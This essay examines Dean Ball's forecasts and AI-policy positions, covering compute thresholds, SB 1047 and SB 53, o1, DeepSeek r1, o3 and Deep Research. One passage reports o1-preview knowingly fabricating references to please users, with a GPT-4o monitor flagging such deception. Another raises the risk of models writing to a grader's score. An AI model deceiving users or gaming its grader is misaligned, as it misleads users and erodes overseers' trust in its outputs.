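# Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional on reasoning models, AI agents and the approach of transformative AI

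## Dean Ball and his views before reasoning models

Dean W. Ball is an American writer on artificial intelligence policy and the author of Hyperdimensional, a newsletter he began on 9 January 2024. Before that, he studied history and spent about a decade in think tanks and foundations, much of it working on state and local government. His Mercatus Center profile, *Dean W. Ball*, lists the Manhattan Institute, the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation and Stanford's Hoover Institution. He left Hoover for a research fellowship at Mercatus, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. From April to August 2025 he worked as an adviser in the White House's science and technology office and was the main staff author of the administration's AI Action Plan, as Yascha Mounk notes in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation,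 a technology-policy think tank. In mid-2026 he joined OpenAI, where he heads a policy team.

Ball wrote almost every week about what he expected AI to do soon and what he thought government should do about it, so readers can check whether changes in his forecasts led to changes in his advice. He began as one of the better-known opponents of laws aimed at AI models.

### Terms, and two kinds of catastrophe

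A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A law with a compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set number of operations, such as 10^26. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises as training methods improve, so a newer model with training compute below a fixed threshold can match an older one above it.

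Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses to answer a request. Reasoning models, which first became available to the public with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, use a lot of it because they work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Labs train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. An agent is a language model set up to plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and a coding agent does this by writing and running code.

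Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work done on computers. Definitions vary, and Ball doubts any is exact. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that can automate scientific research, complex software engineering and much else. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement, is AI systems building better AI systems. Many people expect it to be the route from AGI to superintelligence.

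People fear two kinds of catastrophe from such systems. In catastrophic misuse, somebody uses AI to make a pathogen or attack computer networks that a country depends on. In loss of human control, an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended and they cannot stop it. Ball's interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that takes AI risk seriously, suggested in late 2025 that the best predictor of people's views on AI governance is often how plausible they find loss of control. Ball finds it fairly unlikely. He told the interviewer that he thinks about the question mainly in terms of incentives, and that a violent takeover does not seem to him the best way for an AI to achieve its goals.

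### Classical liberalism and the rule about conduct

Ball calls himself a classical liberal. In the founding post of Hyperdimensional, he wrote that government's main jobs are keeping citizens secure, upholding the rule of law and protecting property, and that he distrusts a large role for it in the economy. In AI policy, this distrust rests partly on his argument that nobody, including the state, knows what it would concretely mean for a technology with so many uses to spread in a wholly "beneficial" way. He argued that society therefore has to work out the answer over a long time. He added that no amount of regulatory will can make a general-purpose technology impossible to abuse.

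From this he drew a working rule: government should regulate what people do with AI and leave the models alone. He refined it in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post from spring 2024 on the difference between regulating the use of a technology and regulating conduct. Take a company that screens job applicants with AI. A law about models would make the lab test or certify the model before releasing it. A law about use would make the employer file an assessment before switching the software on. A law about conduct would forbid the employer to discriminate, whatever tool it used, and in most places that law already exists. (Ball was less absolute than the slogan. In the same post he agreed that the Biden administration's reporting requirement for models at or above 10^26 operations was basically fine, because there was no consensus about what such models would be able to do.)

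He also thought legislators were doing things in the wrong order. His early-2024 post *Science, Standards, Laws*, summarised by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits, called it "backwards" to punish developers for bad outcomes before there are technical standards for a properly functioning model. He warned that without such standards, any misuse becomes the developer's fault, which is not how liability works for any other product.

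Biological weapons were the hard case for this rule, and Ball's answer was to regulate something physical. In *What Good AI Policy Looks Like* he praised federal guidance on nucleic acid synthesis, the manufacture of DNA and RNA to order, while judging that the language models of the day posed no particularly salient risk of biological or chemical attack. An attacker who gets a recipe from a model still has to make the molecule, and the machines that make it are far easier to police than software. That argument is good, and it holds even if the models become dangerous. But it does not apply to cyberattacks, which need no equipment like a DNA synthesiser to turn a model's output into damage. The conduct rule also has a wider gap, which someone who finds loss of control unlikely can accept: it presupposes a person whose conduct the law can punish, and in a loss-of-control case there may be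 no such person.

Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* (2026) challenged Ball's philosophy itself. It cited his remark that he views the state as "a kind of tragic necessity" and is intrigued by the thought that AI might one day take over some of its core functions. It argued that classical liberals oppose top-down projects to remake the world, yet leaving the AI industry alone may let a handful of firms carry one out. Ball replied that he does not expect a single world-governing AI. He acknowledged a tension and compared it to the Industrial Revolution, which was largely "done to people rather than by them" and in his view ended well, though a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it.

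### AGI sooner than expected

Ball opposed regulation even though he expected AI to become powerful. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, one of his first posts, he predicted that everyone would have an AI assistant with expertise in every technical field, and soon after that the equivalent of a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. He also expected a deeper change, the fusion of people with their machines, but was vague about whether it would take decades or a few years.

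Within weeks he was more worried about time. On 15 February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5, a model with an unusually long context. Context is the text a model can take into account at once, and it is measured in tokens. Bownds (2024), in *Gemini 1.5*, puts a token at about three-quarters of a word. Google reported research results with 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, and Ball used that figure in a post on AGI shortly afterwards. The post is almost certainly *AGI and Political Unrest*, which dates from late February or early March, judging by its place in Hyperdimensional's *Sitemap*.

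As the Alexander Hamilton Institute reports the argument, many people had assumed that the first AGI would be roughly equal to an average person. But a system that can hold the entire US tax code in memory while it works is very different from an average person, even if it does other things no better. So Ball thought the first AGI might far exceed most or even all humans in some important respects, and that the disruption could come "on a more compressed timeline than I had expected, say, one year ago".

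This was a lot to infer from one announcement. Willison (2024), in *Our next-generation model*, reported that Google planned a general release at 128,000 tokens and a limited preview at one million, with 10 million only a research result. The headline finding was near-perfect recall, but finding a passage in a long text is easier than reasoning well about all of it. Ball's broader point, that machine ability would be uneven and superhuman in places from the start, does not depend on the 10 million figure.

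In the same post he called AGI "potentially destabilizing" and said that it would probably test humanity harder than any earlier change in technology. He mostly meant political instability. He thought AI might cause mass unemployment, at least for a while, would give individuals powers that only large corporations had possessed, and would further disrupt the ways a society decides what is true. All this might coincide with a war, another pandemic, widespread blackouts or a crisis over the federal debt. He still opposed most regulation, and said that he had started the newsletter partly to resist rules that might constrain AI before it found its place in society. These positions are consistent if, as he believed, a clumsy state is itself a source of instability, but less so if the danger comes from the models themselves.

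By the summer Ball had put a rough date on AGI. In *Where I Stand on the Biggest AI Issues* he expected AI that could automate most of the tasks in most productive computer work "within the next decade or so", provided that chips kept improving, investment and energy held up, and no war broke out over Taiwan. He thought labs would make models like GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 better at formal reasoning and planning, and give them search engines and places to run code. An orchestrating agent would then hand out work to other agents, so that a user could summon a temporary company of digital minds to solve one problem. Ball published this a couple of months before o1, and the labs then took roughly the path he described, though his timeline was loose.

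Ball did not believe a single mind could be clever enough to discover the nature of dark matter just by thinking. He argued that knowledge comes from a process that needs constant feedback from the world, which slows thought to something like human speed. Experiments also cost money. If AI produced a wave of discoveries, he expected demand for capital to surge and push up interest rates. He named the resulting debt crisis as the biggest threat AI posed to the West, ahead of bioweapons or war with China. His argument does show that thinking alone has limits, but how much the need for feedback slows progress depends on the field. The bottleneck is weak in mathematics and much of software, where a machine can check its own work in seconds.

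### SB 1047

Ball became well known through California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The bill covered developers of the largest models. It originally set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, and by July legislators had introduced a training cost threshold of $100 million, as Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* noted. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill would require developers, and companies supplying them with computing power, to put safeguards in place against "critical harms", and would create a state body to oversee the work. Developers would have to write and follow a safety protocol, test for dangerous capabilities and be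 able to shut the model down.

Concerns about both misuse and loss of control motivated California's SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of dangers up to and including human extinction through loss of control. The state Senate had already passed the bill 32–1.

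Ball made his case in an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024). He wrote that developers would have to guarantee under penalty of perjury that their models had no "hazardous capability", whether the model acted alone or on a person's instructions. Nobody can easily promise that about a general-purpose tool, just as a computer maker can't easily promise that no customer will commit fraud. Ball dismissed the bill's other scenarios, in which models commit crimes autonomously or "escape" from data centres, as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". This is the weakest part of the email, because he describes how the scenarios sound without addressing whether they could happen.

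His remaining objections concerned government more than AI. On a Lawfare podcast, he complained that one state was in effect legislating "on behalf of all Americans". According to *Guide to SB 1047*, he also warned that a new regulator would look for things to regulate.

In August, Wiener amended the bill to remove the criminal penalty for perjury, drop the proposed new agency and ask developers for "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". Nathan Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, presented the bill as light-touch legislation. The changes addressed much of Ball's April email, but in *SB 1047 is Amended* he still called it "a fundamentally flawed bill". By then he objected mostly to the idea of a state supervising models at all.

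Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, though not really for Ball's reasons. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Newsom objected that a law confined to the largest models could create a false sense of security while smaller ones proved just as dangerous. Taken at face value, his objection supports covering more models, and Ball seems to have recognised this. By the Alexander Hamilton Institute's summary, he warned in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that attempts to over-regulate AI would probably continue.

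### What Ball says he got wrong

On 19 December 2024 Ball reviewed his first year in *One Down, Many To Go*. He stood by his opposition to SB 1047 "in every way", though he acknowledged that the final text was much improved. He noted that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had cited Ball's writing as an influence on his view of the bill. Ball regretted treating the AI safety community as an enemy, especially on X, and helping to create an unhealthy partisan divide by presenting the bill as a fork in the road for civilisation. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who discussed the veto with him on the Lawfare podcast, described the other side of that divide, where support for SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the safety community. By the end of the summer Ball had made friends in that community, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with whom he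 wrote a proposal for transparency at frontier labs.

His larger admission was that he had focused on the wrong bill. While he wrote about California, Colorado passed SB 205, which concerns algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment by automated decisions. His op-ed against it came out on the day the governor signed it. He also retracted his earlier favorable comments on a similar bill in Connecticut. The Colorado law put compliance duties on ordinary businesses that wanted to use AI, and exposed them and the developers to liability on what he considered vague grounds. To Ball, this law, which had nothing to do with killer robots or bioweapons, was the projection of state power he had feared most.

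He traced the mistake to his early scheme, in which rules on models were bad and rules on applications were good. He now thought a rule on applications could be worse if it made people clear bureaucratic hurdles before using AI at all, much as environmental permitting does for construction. He gave up the scheme for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities. He also wished he had spent more of the year saying what policy should look like, and promised to do so in 2025. One result was Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written before he entered the White House. It proposes that laws on frontier AI should cover the large companies that develop it, rather than particular models or their uses.

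## OpenAI's o1 and laws based on training compute

On 12 September 2024, while Governor Newsom was still deciding whether to sign SB 1047, OpenAI released the first o1 models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The following week, in *An Extraordinary Alien* (2024), Ball wrote that he suspected they had ended what he called the first era of AI policy. In that era, legislators who did not want to hamper innovation put light rules on only the largest models, treating size, usually measured by training compute, as a good enough guide to what a model could do.

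### How o1 learned to reason

OpenAI disclosed little about its method. OpenAI (2024) wrote in the o1 system card, the safety report it published with the models, that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to make them reason in a chain of thought, which is text a model writes for itself before it answers. Ball described the likely method four months later in a Lawfare article, *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (2025). Developers start with an ordinary language model and give it hard problems in mathematics, science or coding. The model writes out long attempts, and the training process rewards those that end in a correct answer. Attempts that include a double-check succeed more often, so training makes double-checking more common without anyone having to program it in.

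This is also why o1's mathematics scores rose with thinking time. It could use the extra time to break a problem into parts, abandon a method that wasn't working and catch its own mistakes, while a model that must answer at once gets a single try. OpenAI's chart showed o1's scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for gifted high-school students, rising as the model used more computing power to answer. Ball compared o1 to somebody who has studied physics for three months and then faces hard questions. That person will do better with pen and paper in a quiet room than by blurting out the first thing that comes to mind.

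Ball wrote that the new models ranked among the top 10,000 or so people on Earth on some mathematics tests. The smaller model, o1-mini, impressed him more. It beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest of Meta's Llama models on the AIME, and it wrote him simple iPhone apps in under a minute, for pennies. He called the two models the first that were "genuine programmers rather than coding assistants".

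Ball acknowledged flaws in the models, which sometimes miscounted the r's in "strawberry". If a user phrased a plain question like a riddle, the models often gave the counterintuitive answer that a riddle would call for, which he attributed to "dumb pattern matching". They made no notable progress on the ARC Prize, a test built from spatial puzzles unlike anything in the training data, and they did worse than GPT-4o on many ordinary prompts.

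Ball was relaxed about the safety results. He reported that OpenAI now considered the bioweapons risk from its models "moderate", meaning they might give an expert some real help, probably by speeding up work the expert could do anyway. The models also deceived users in experiments, but they applied OpenAI's rules better than earlier models did in ambiguous cases, and overall he thought this was good news. The system card partly supports him. OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor about 100,000 of o1-preview's answers and the reasoning behind them, and it flagged 0.8% as deceptive. In roughly half of those, the reasoning showed some awareness that the answer was wrong. Typically a user had asked for references, and the model, which could not search the internet, made them up. OpenAI found no deception except to satisfy the user. But the monitor had scored only 92% on a small validation set, so it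 can only roughly measure something that happens less than 1% of the time.

Ball expected transformative AI by the end of the decade and was "more confident in that forecast than ever before". His estimate that summer had been looser. He also told readers to expect faster progress, and progress did speed up. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. It dates the change to April 2024, five months before o1 came out, so o1 cannot have started it. A separate measure from the evaluation group METR shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

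### The argument against thresholds

Ball thought most laws on AI models assumed that labs could make a model much more capable only by making it bigger, and that training compute determined capability. In his view, o1 disproved the first assumption and complicated the second. OpenAI had improved its models by teaching them to reason, and the models did better when they had longer to think. The same model could now be more or less capable depending on how much computing power was used to run it.

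The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" for models trained with 10^25 operations, the Biden executive order required reports at 10^26, and SB 1047 also used 10^26. Ball did not know how much compute o1-preview or o1-mini had taken, but said he would be surprised if either crossed any of these thresholds. A future o1-mini with dangerous coding skills could therefore reach the public without triggering any of the three thresholds. Ball acknowledged that the EU has other ways to designate a model, and that OpenAI had given the US AI Safety Institute early access.

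A government might respond by policing inference as well as training. Ball argued that this would require surveilling all use of language models, directly or through labs and cloud companies, and would drive users towards systems the state could not monitor. A government might instead cover many more models, but this would harm competition and the small developers it had meant to spare. Ball concluded that pre-emptive rules on models might not work at all. He again advised regulating conduct, and added that society should become more robust through technical standards, clearer liability and public infrastructure.

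The step about surveillance is the weakest. A regulator who worries about thinking time does not have to watch anybody's chats, because it can make the lab test the model before release with a generous allowance of inference compute. Evaluators have since moved that way. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute explained that standard tests cap how much compute an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes its measured capability and even how fast the frontier appears to move. So Ball was right about inference, but there is a response to it that he did not consider. (It is an imperfect one, since a determined user can always spend more than the evaluators did.)

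Thresholds also have a better defence than the one Ball attacked. Supporters can treat a threshold as a first filter, an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, without believing that compute measures danger. A lab can also tell before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that the cost of the biggest training runs automatically exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that runs on this scale need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and that regulators could roughly predict what a run would produce. Ball himself expected large training runs to continue and to stay visible to the state.

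A first filter can catch harmless models, since that only leads to some unnecessary testing, but it must not miss many dangerous ones. CSET claims a strong correlation between compute and capability only "for a given type of AI model", and o1 was a new type.

### Thresholds two years later

In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so defining training more broadly would not bring these models over the 10^26 threshold. Vladimir Nesov commented there that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to exceed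 the threshold. Even so, Ball's central claim that frontier models can fall below it has held up.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, though it expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that a 10^26 rule alone can miss capable models. He said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

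Lowering the compute threshold would keep a law effective for longer, but perhaps not much longer. In *Novus Ordo Seclorum*, Ball (2025) put gains in algorithmic efficiency at 400–500% a year. At that pace, a lab could match today's 10^26 model with 10^25 operations in under a year and a half.

California kept the higher figure in SB 53, the successor to SB 1047 that Newsom signed in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning. This deals with part of the problem, but the law still ignores the compute a model uses to answer. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend its own threshold in light of improvements in algorithms and hardware, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The center would rather define frontier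 models by their capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already objected that if discovering a dangerous capability brings a lab under the law, the lab has a reason not to look for one.

### DeepSeek r1

Towards the end of his o1 essay, Ball correctly predicted that a Chinese company would produce a similar model "within a few months, and perhaps sooner". DeepSeek, which was spun off from a Chinese hedge fund, released r1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. It matched or came close to o1 on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming, at about one twenty-seventh of the price. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek also released smaller versions that ran on a good laptop, which Ball had guessed in September might be possible in six to twelve months. However, DeepSeek's v3, the model on which r1 was built, frequently claimed to be made by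 OpenAI, and Ball thought it very likely that DeepSeek had trained it on the output of OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's r1 also strengthens Ball's case against thresholds. DeepSeek put the marginal cost of training v3 at $5.5 million. Unless the reinforcement learning cost many times more than that, r1 would have fallen far below the $100 million threshold in SB 1047.

Commentators asked whether American export controls on AI chips had failed and whether compute still mattered, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Ball argued in Lawfare that the controls mattered more than ever. DeepSeek had used chips that Nvidia designed to exploit a flaw in the 2022 controls. The government had corrected the flaw in 2023, and newer American chips might widen the gap again. More importantly, he thought people misunderstood what the controls were for. They can deny China the computing power to run advanced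 models for millions or billions of people, which is where he thought the economic and military benefits came from. Such a shortage does more harm with reasoning models, because they need so much compute to answer. The controls were never likely to stop one company from reaching one benchmark, since good researchers can discover training methods for themselves.

This fits his warning in the o1 essay that nobody should count on keeping advanced models out of adversaries' hands, but it does little to ease concerns about misuse, because a terrorist needs only one capable model. Ball thought that neither o1 nor r1 could yet support truly dangerous uses, such as large autonomous cyberattacks, and that the benefits of openly downloadable models outweighed their risks until such capabilities appeared. He did not explain what anyone could then do about copies already in circulation.

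Two days after the Lawfare article, in *Novus Ordo Seclorum*, Ball wrote that r1 had not especially shocked him, because he had "priced in" a Chinese o1. He was surprised by the panic, and shocked "that this is the trend we are on". DeepSeek's cheap training run was about what close observers should have expected from the usual yearly gains in efficiency. Chips were also improving, companies were buying vastly more of them, and labs had now found a way to make models think. If r1 was on trend, more weeks like that one were coming. He guessed that the transformation would be slower than the most bullish forecasters thought but still, in some ways, much faster than the average person expected. Despite his alarm, he asked almost nothing of government, writing that policy was at least as likely to harm as to help.

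### From SB 1047 to SB 53

By September 2025 Ball supported SB 53, another bill by Senator Wiener. Wiblin, who interviewed him that month for 80,000 Hours, attributes the change to Ball being impressed by reasoning models. Ball told him that he had seen o1-preview within about a month of SB 1047's final amendments, and that it was "pretty apparent to me how quickly this was going to ramp up". Superhuman mathematical reasoning, at the very least, seemed "well within sight", which changed things significantly for him. He believed that stronger versions of the reasoning models of the day, combined with a large search, could settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. But he also credited a growing "mutual understanding" with the people behind SB 1047 and "some evolution that's independent of AI capabilities", and he thought he had been a little too bullish about reinforcement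 learning.

The dates suggest that o1 was only part of the reason. In September 2024 Ball used o1 as an argument against SB 1047, and that December, after three months of reasoning models, he still stood by his opposition to the bill. He also liked the main idea of SB 53 before the bill was written, calling transparency about safety plans "just a good idea" on the Lawfare podcast after SB 1047 was vetoed. Most likely, o1 made him more willing to act soon on a measure he already favoured.

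SB 53 also differed from SB 1047, which would have created legal duties to prevent catastrophic harm and let the attorney general seek damages. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener's press release on the California Senate website presents it as codifying voluntary commitments. According to the California Assembly's analysis, late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described it as much weaker than SB 1047. Ball told Transformer he was about 75% confident that the bill would become law by the end of September, which it did.

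Ball told 80,000 Hours that he wants disclosure for two main reasons. Disclosure shows the public and the government what labs are doing about catastrophic risks, and it makes the labs think hard, because courts may later use the disclosures to judge whether a lab was at fault. Neither reason depends on a particular forecast, which matters to Ball because he said that being 60 or 70% confident in a vision of the future is not enough to justify imposing policies on everyone else.

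Ball still disliked one part of SB 53, the compute threshold, which had remained "despite my best efforts". He predicted that thresholds would "age really poorly". Kaplan published Anthropic's figures a little over fourteen months later.

### Regulating companies

As a replacement, Ball proposed the trigger he had designed with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor. Their sample legal language would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball likes this measure because research spending is tax-deductible, so companies already track it and would rather overstate it than hide it.

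A spending trigger also avoids questions about what counts as training compute, such as whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic data, failed training runs, or learning that continues after a model's release. In a worse case, a model above the compute threshold might discover an architecture that lets the lab train a more powerful successor with much less compute. The successor could then fall below the threshold, but the company's spending would still bring it under the law.

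Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the danger does not lie in any single model. A lab might let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret through poor security, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might also run hundreds of small models as a team, each below the threshold. Ball compares frontier labs to banks for this reason. Supervisors examine the bank itself because its products change constantly and their safety depends on how the bank is run, whereas a regulator can approve an individual drug because it doesn't usually change after it ships.

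This settles whom to regulate but not how strictly. Covered companies might only have to disclose their riskiest activities, or they might face inspections like those at nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered hybrids, such as a law that applies to a whole company once it has trained a model with 10^26 operations, and thought these could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 is roughly this kind of hybrid, since its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a rich and very efficient lab could in principle fall outside the law. In Washington, the executive branch has been considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. As Lawfare describes this kind of organisation, its rules would have the force of law for all frontier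 developers, subject to appeal, so it too would need a test for which companies count as frontier developers.

Companies might try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious among so few firms. Cheap imitators such as the maker of r1 are a harder problem, because a law aimed at the biggest spenders may miss a frugal lab that catches up with them in four months. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if highly dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the leading companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and that they have no "very good answer" to the remaining risk. They would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly by using frontier models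 for defence. They write that strict limits on who may possess powerful models might conceivably be needed, but would threaten personal liberty and might well fail without close international coordination.

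## From o3 and Deep Research to coding agents

On 20 December 2024, the day after Ball published the review of his first year, OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to o1. It did far better on ARC-AGI, the spatial puzzles o1 had struggled with three months earlier. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7% of a semi-private set of 100 puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times the computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. With the extra computing power, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of six. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) suggests that OpenAI then took the most common answer. ARC Prize later estimated that the higher score cost $4,560 a puzzle, while a person costs about $5.

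The model also solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems Epoch AI had introduced that November. The previous best was 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the hardest of these problems to "resist AIs for several years at least".

These scores should be discounted somewhat. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not consider it AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributors did not know this. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different and weaker model. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that it scored near 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch's own test. It scored under 3% on ARC's next set of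 puzzles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

Later models soon made up the difference. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). That month OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed software that saved its reasoning between moves to reach that score, and it scored 62.7% with the standard set-up.

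Ball responded to o3 in *2025*, a Hyperdimensional essay of 9 January on the year ahead. He now saw ordinary language models as a "feedstock" of intelligence, which reinforcement learning could cultivate. He expected models to be among the top 1% of people at mathematics and coding by the end of the year, and saw about a 25% chance that one would solve or meaningfully advance an unsolved mathematics problem by then. The coding forecast was cautious, since o3's preview already ranked with roughly the world's 200 best competitive programmers. He disliked the phrase "hard takeoff to AGI", which means a very sudden jump, but thought something like it was "conceivable—perhaps even likely". He was more excited than alarmed, though he told readers that they should probably feel some alarm.

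### A trial of Deep Research

In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that ran on o3, searched the web for up to half an hour and wrote a report. It was available only to subscribers paying $200 a month, who got 100 queries. In *Knowledge Navigator*, Ball (2025) compared it to the imaginary research assistant in a 1987 Apple video, an assistant he had wanted since he was a boy.

Ball was struck by how Deep Research changed its plans as it read. He had asked which consumer-protection and civil-rights laws in about a dozen states could apply to AI. It found guidance from a state attorney general, noted the laws cited there, then read their exact text. Ball does policy research the same way, following one primary source to the next. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach the model which actions to take, as well as how to reason.

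Ball got his best result from Deep Research when he asked a tedious question about the software procurement policies of every cabinet-level federal agency. It answered in about ten minutes. He thought the work would have taken him several days and that he would probably never have done it.

He then asked Deep Research how widely algorithmic discrimination has been observed in the real world, a subject he had researched himself. Most online sources call it widespread and urge immediate action, and Deep Research largely repeated them. Ball hinted at questions it might ask, such as whether researchers had compared the algorithms with the people who would otherwise decide, or whether something other than discrimination could explain unequal outcomes, but it never really pursued them. It was also weak on unsolved problems in AI governance, where it offered buzzwords such as "human in the loop",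 and it wrongly stated, without a citation, that SB 1047 would have required "impact assessments".

Ball still judged it "essentially as good as I am at conducting policy research", and probably better than he had been early in his career. This was one enthusiastic user's impression after a few days, and he found faults mainly in answers on subjects he already knew. The answer that impressed him most was about procurement, which he didn't already know, and he does not describe checking it. That answer may really have been better, since agencies publish their procurement rules and a disputed social question has no such source to consult. But a user who doesn't know the subject can easily mistake a fluent report for a correct one.

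Ball could not see why he would ever need a human research assistant again. His only advice to young people was to build up social capital as fast as possible, because their "window may well be closing".

### Work that is cheap to check

A month and a half later, Ball (2025) explained in *Where We Are Headed* why he expected agents to improve at so much office work. He started from reinforcement learning, the training method behind o1, which a lab can use to make a model succeed much more often at a task it sometimes gets right. This works best where answers are easy to check. He invited readers to stop now and then during the working day and ask whether somebody could easily verify that they were doing a task correctly. He suspected the answer would often be yes.

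A clerk who processes suppliers' invoices finds the matching purchase order, enters the amount in the accounts and writes to the supplier if something is wrong. Suppose a model gets three invoices in ten right. A lab can give it thousands of old invoices, let it try each one many times, and have a simple program compare its entries with the company's records. Training then strengthens whatever the successful attempts had in common, so it only works if the model sometimes succeeds.

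The email to the supplier is harder to grade, because no simple program can tell whether it is clear and tactful. Ball's answer is to have another model grade it. He expects models to become better graders as they improve, so progress on such tasks will be slower but still real. He doesn't discuss the risk that the model learns to write what the grader scores highly instead of what suits the supplier. Neither method works well for some parts of the job, such as catching a cleverly faked invoice, because the company may not discover the fraud for months.

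Reliability is another obstacle. Ball wrote that even 99% reliability is "in a different galaxy" from complete success. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, finishes a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Ball therefore doubted that full automation of jobs would come in the next few years. He expected people to handle the awkward cases, much as Waymo's remote staff help its driverless cars when they get stuck.

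### Firms, science and jobs

From this Ball inferred that AI would change firms before it changed most of science. A company could deploy thousands of agents as coders or sales staff and shrink the team again when work ran short. Its leaders would also gain control. An order from a chief executive usually loses something at every layer of management, because people misunderstand it, resent it or carry it out half-heartedly, whereas agents would act on it at once. He expected firms to become heavier at the top and more variable, since more would depend on whoever was in charge. (He noticed that the same technology could give an American president far more direct control of the executive branch.)

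Science would take longer because, as he had argued the summer before, it depends on experiments. If AI produces more theories than laboratories can test, experiments become slower and more expensive. When a result contradicts the theory, researchers have to start again, and after they confirm a discovery, they still need a factory to make the product. Ball expected cancer cures and room-temperature superconductors, but probably not before the mid-to-late 2030s. He made an exception for research that needs only a computer, and in January he had named mathematics, computer science and machine learning as fields of this kind.

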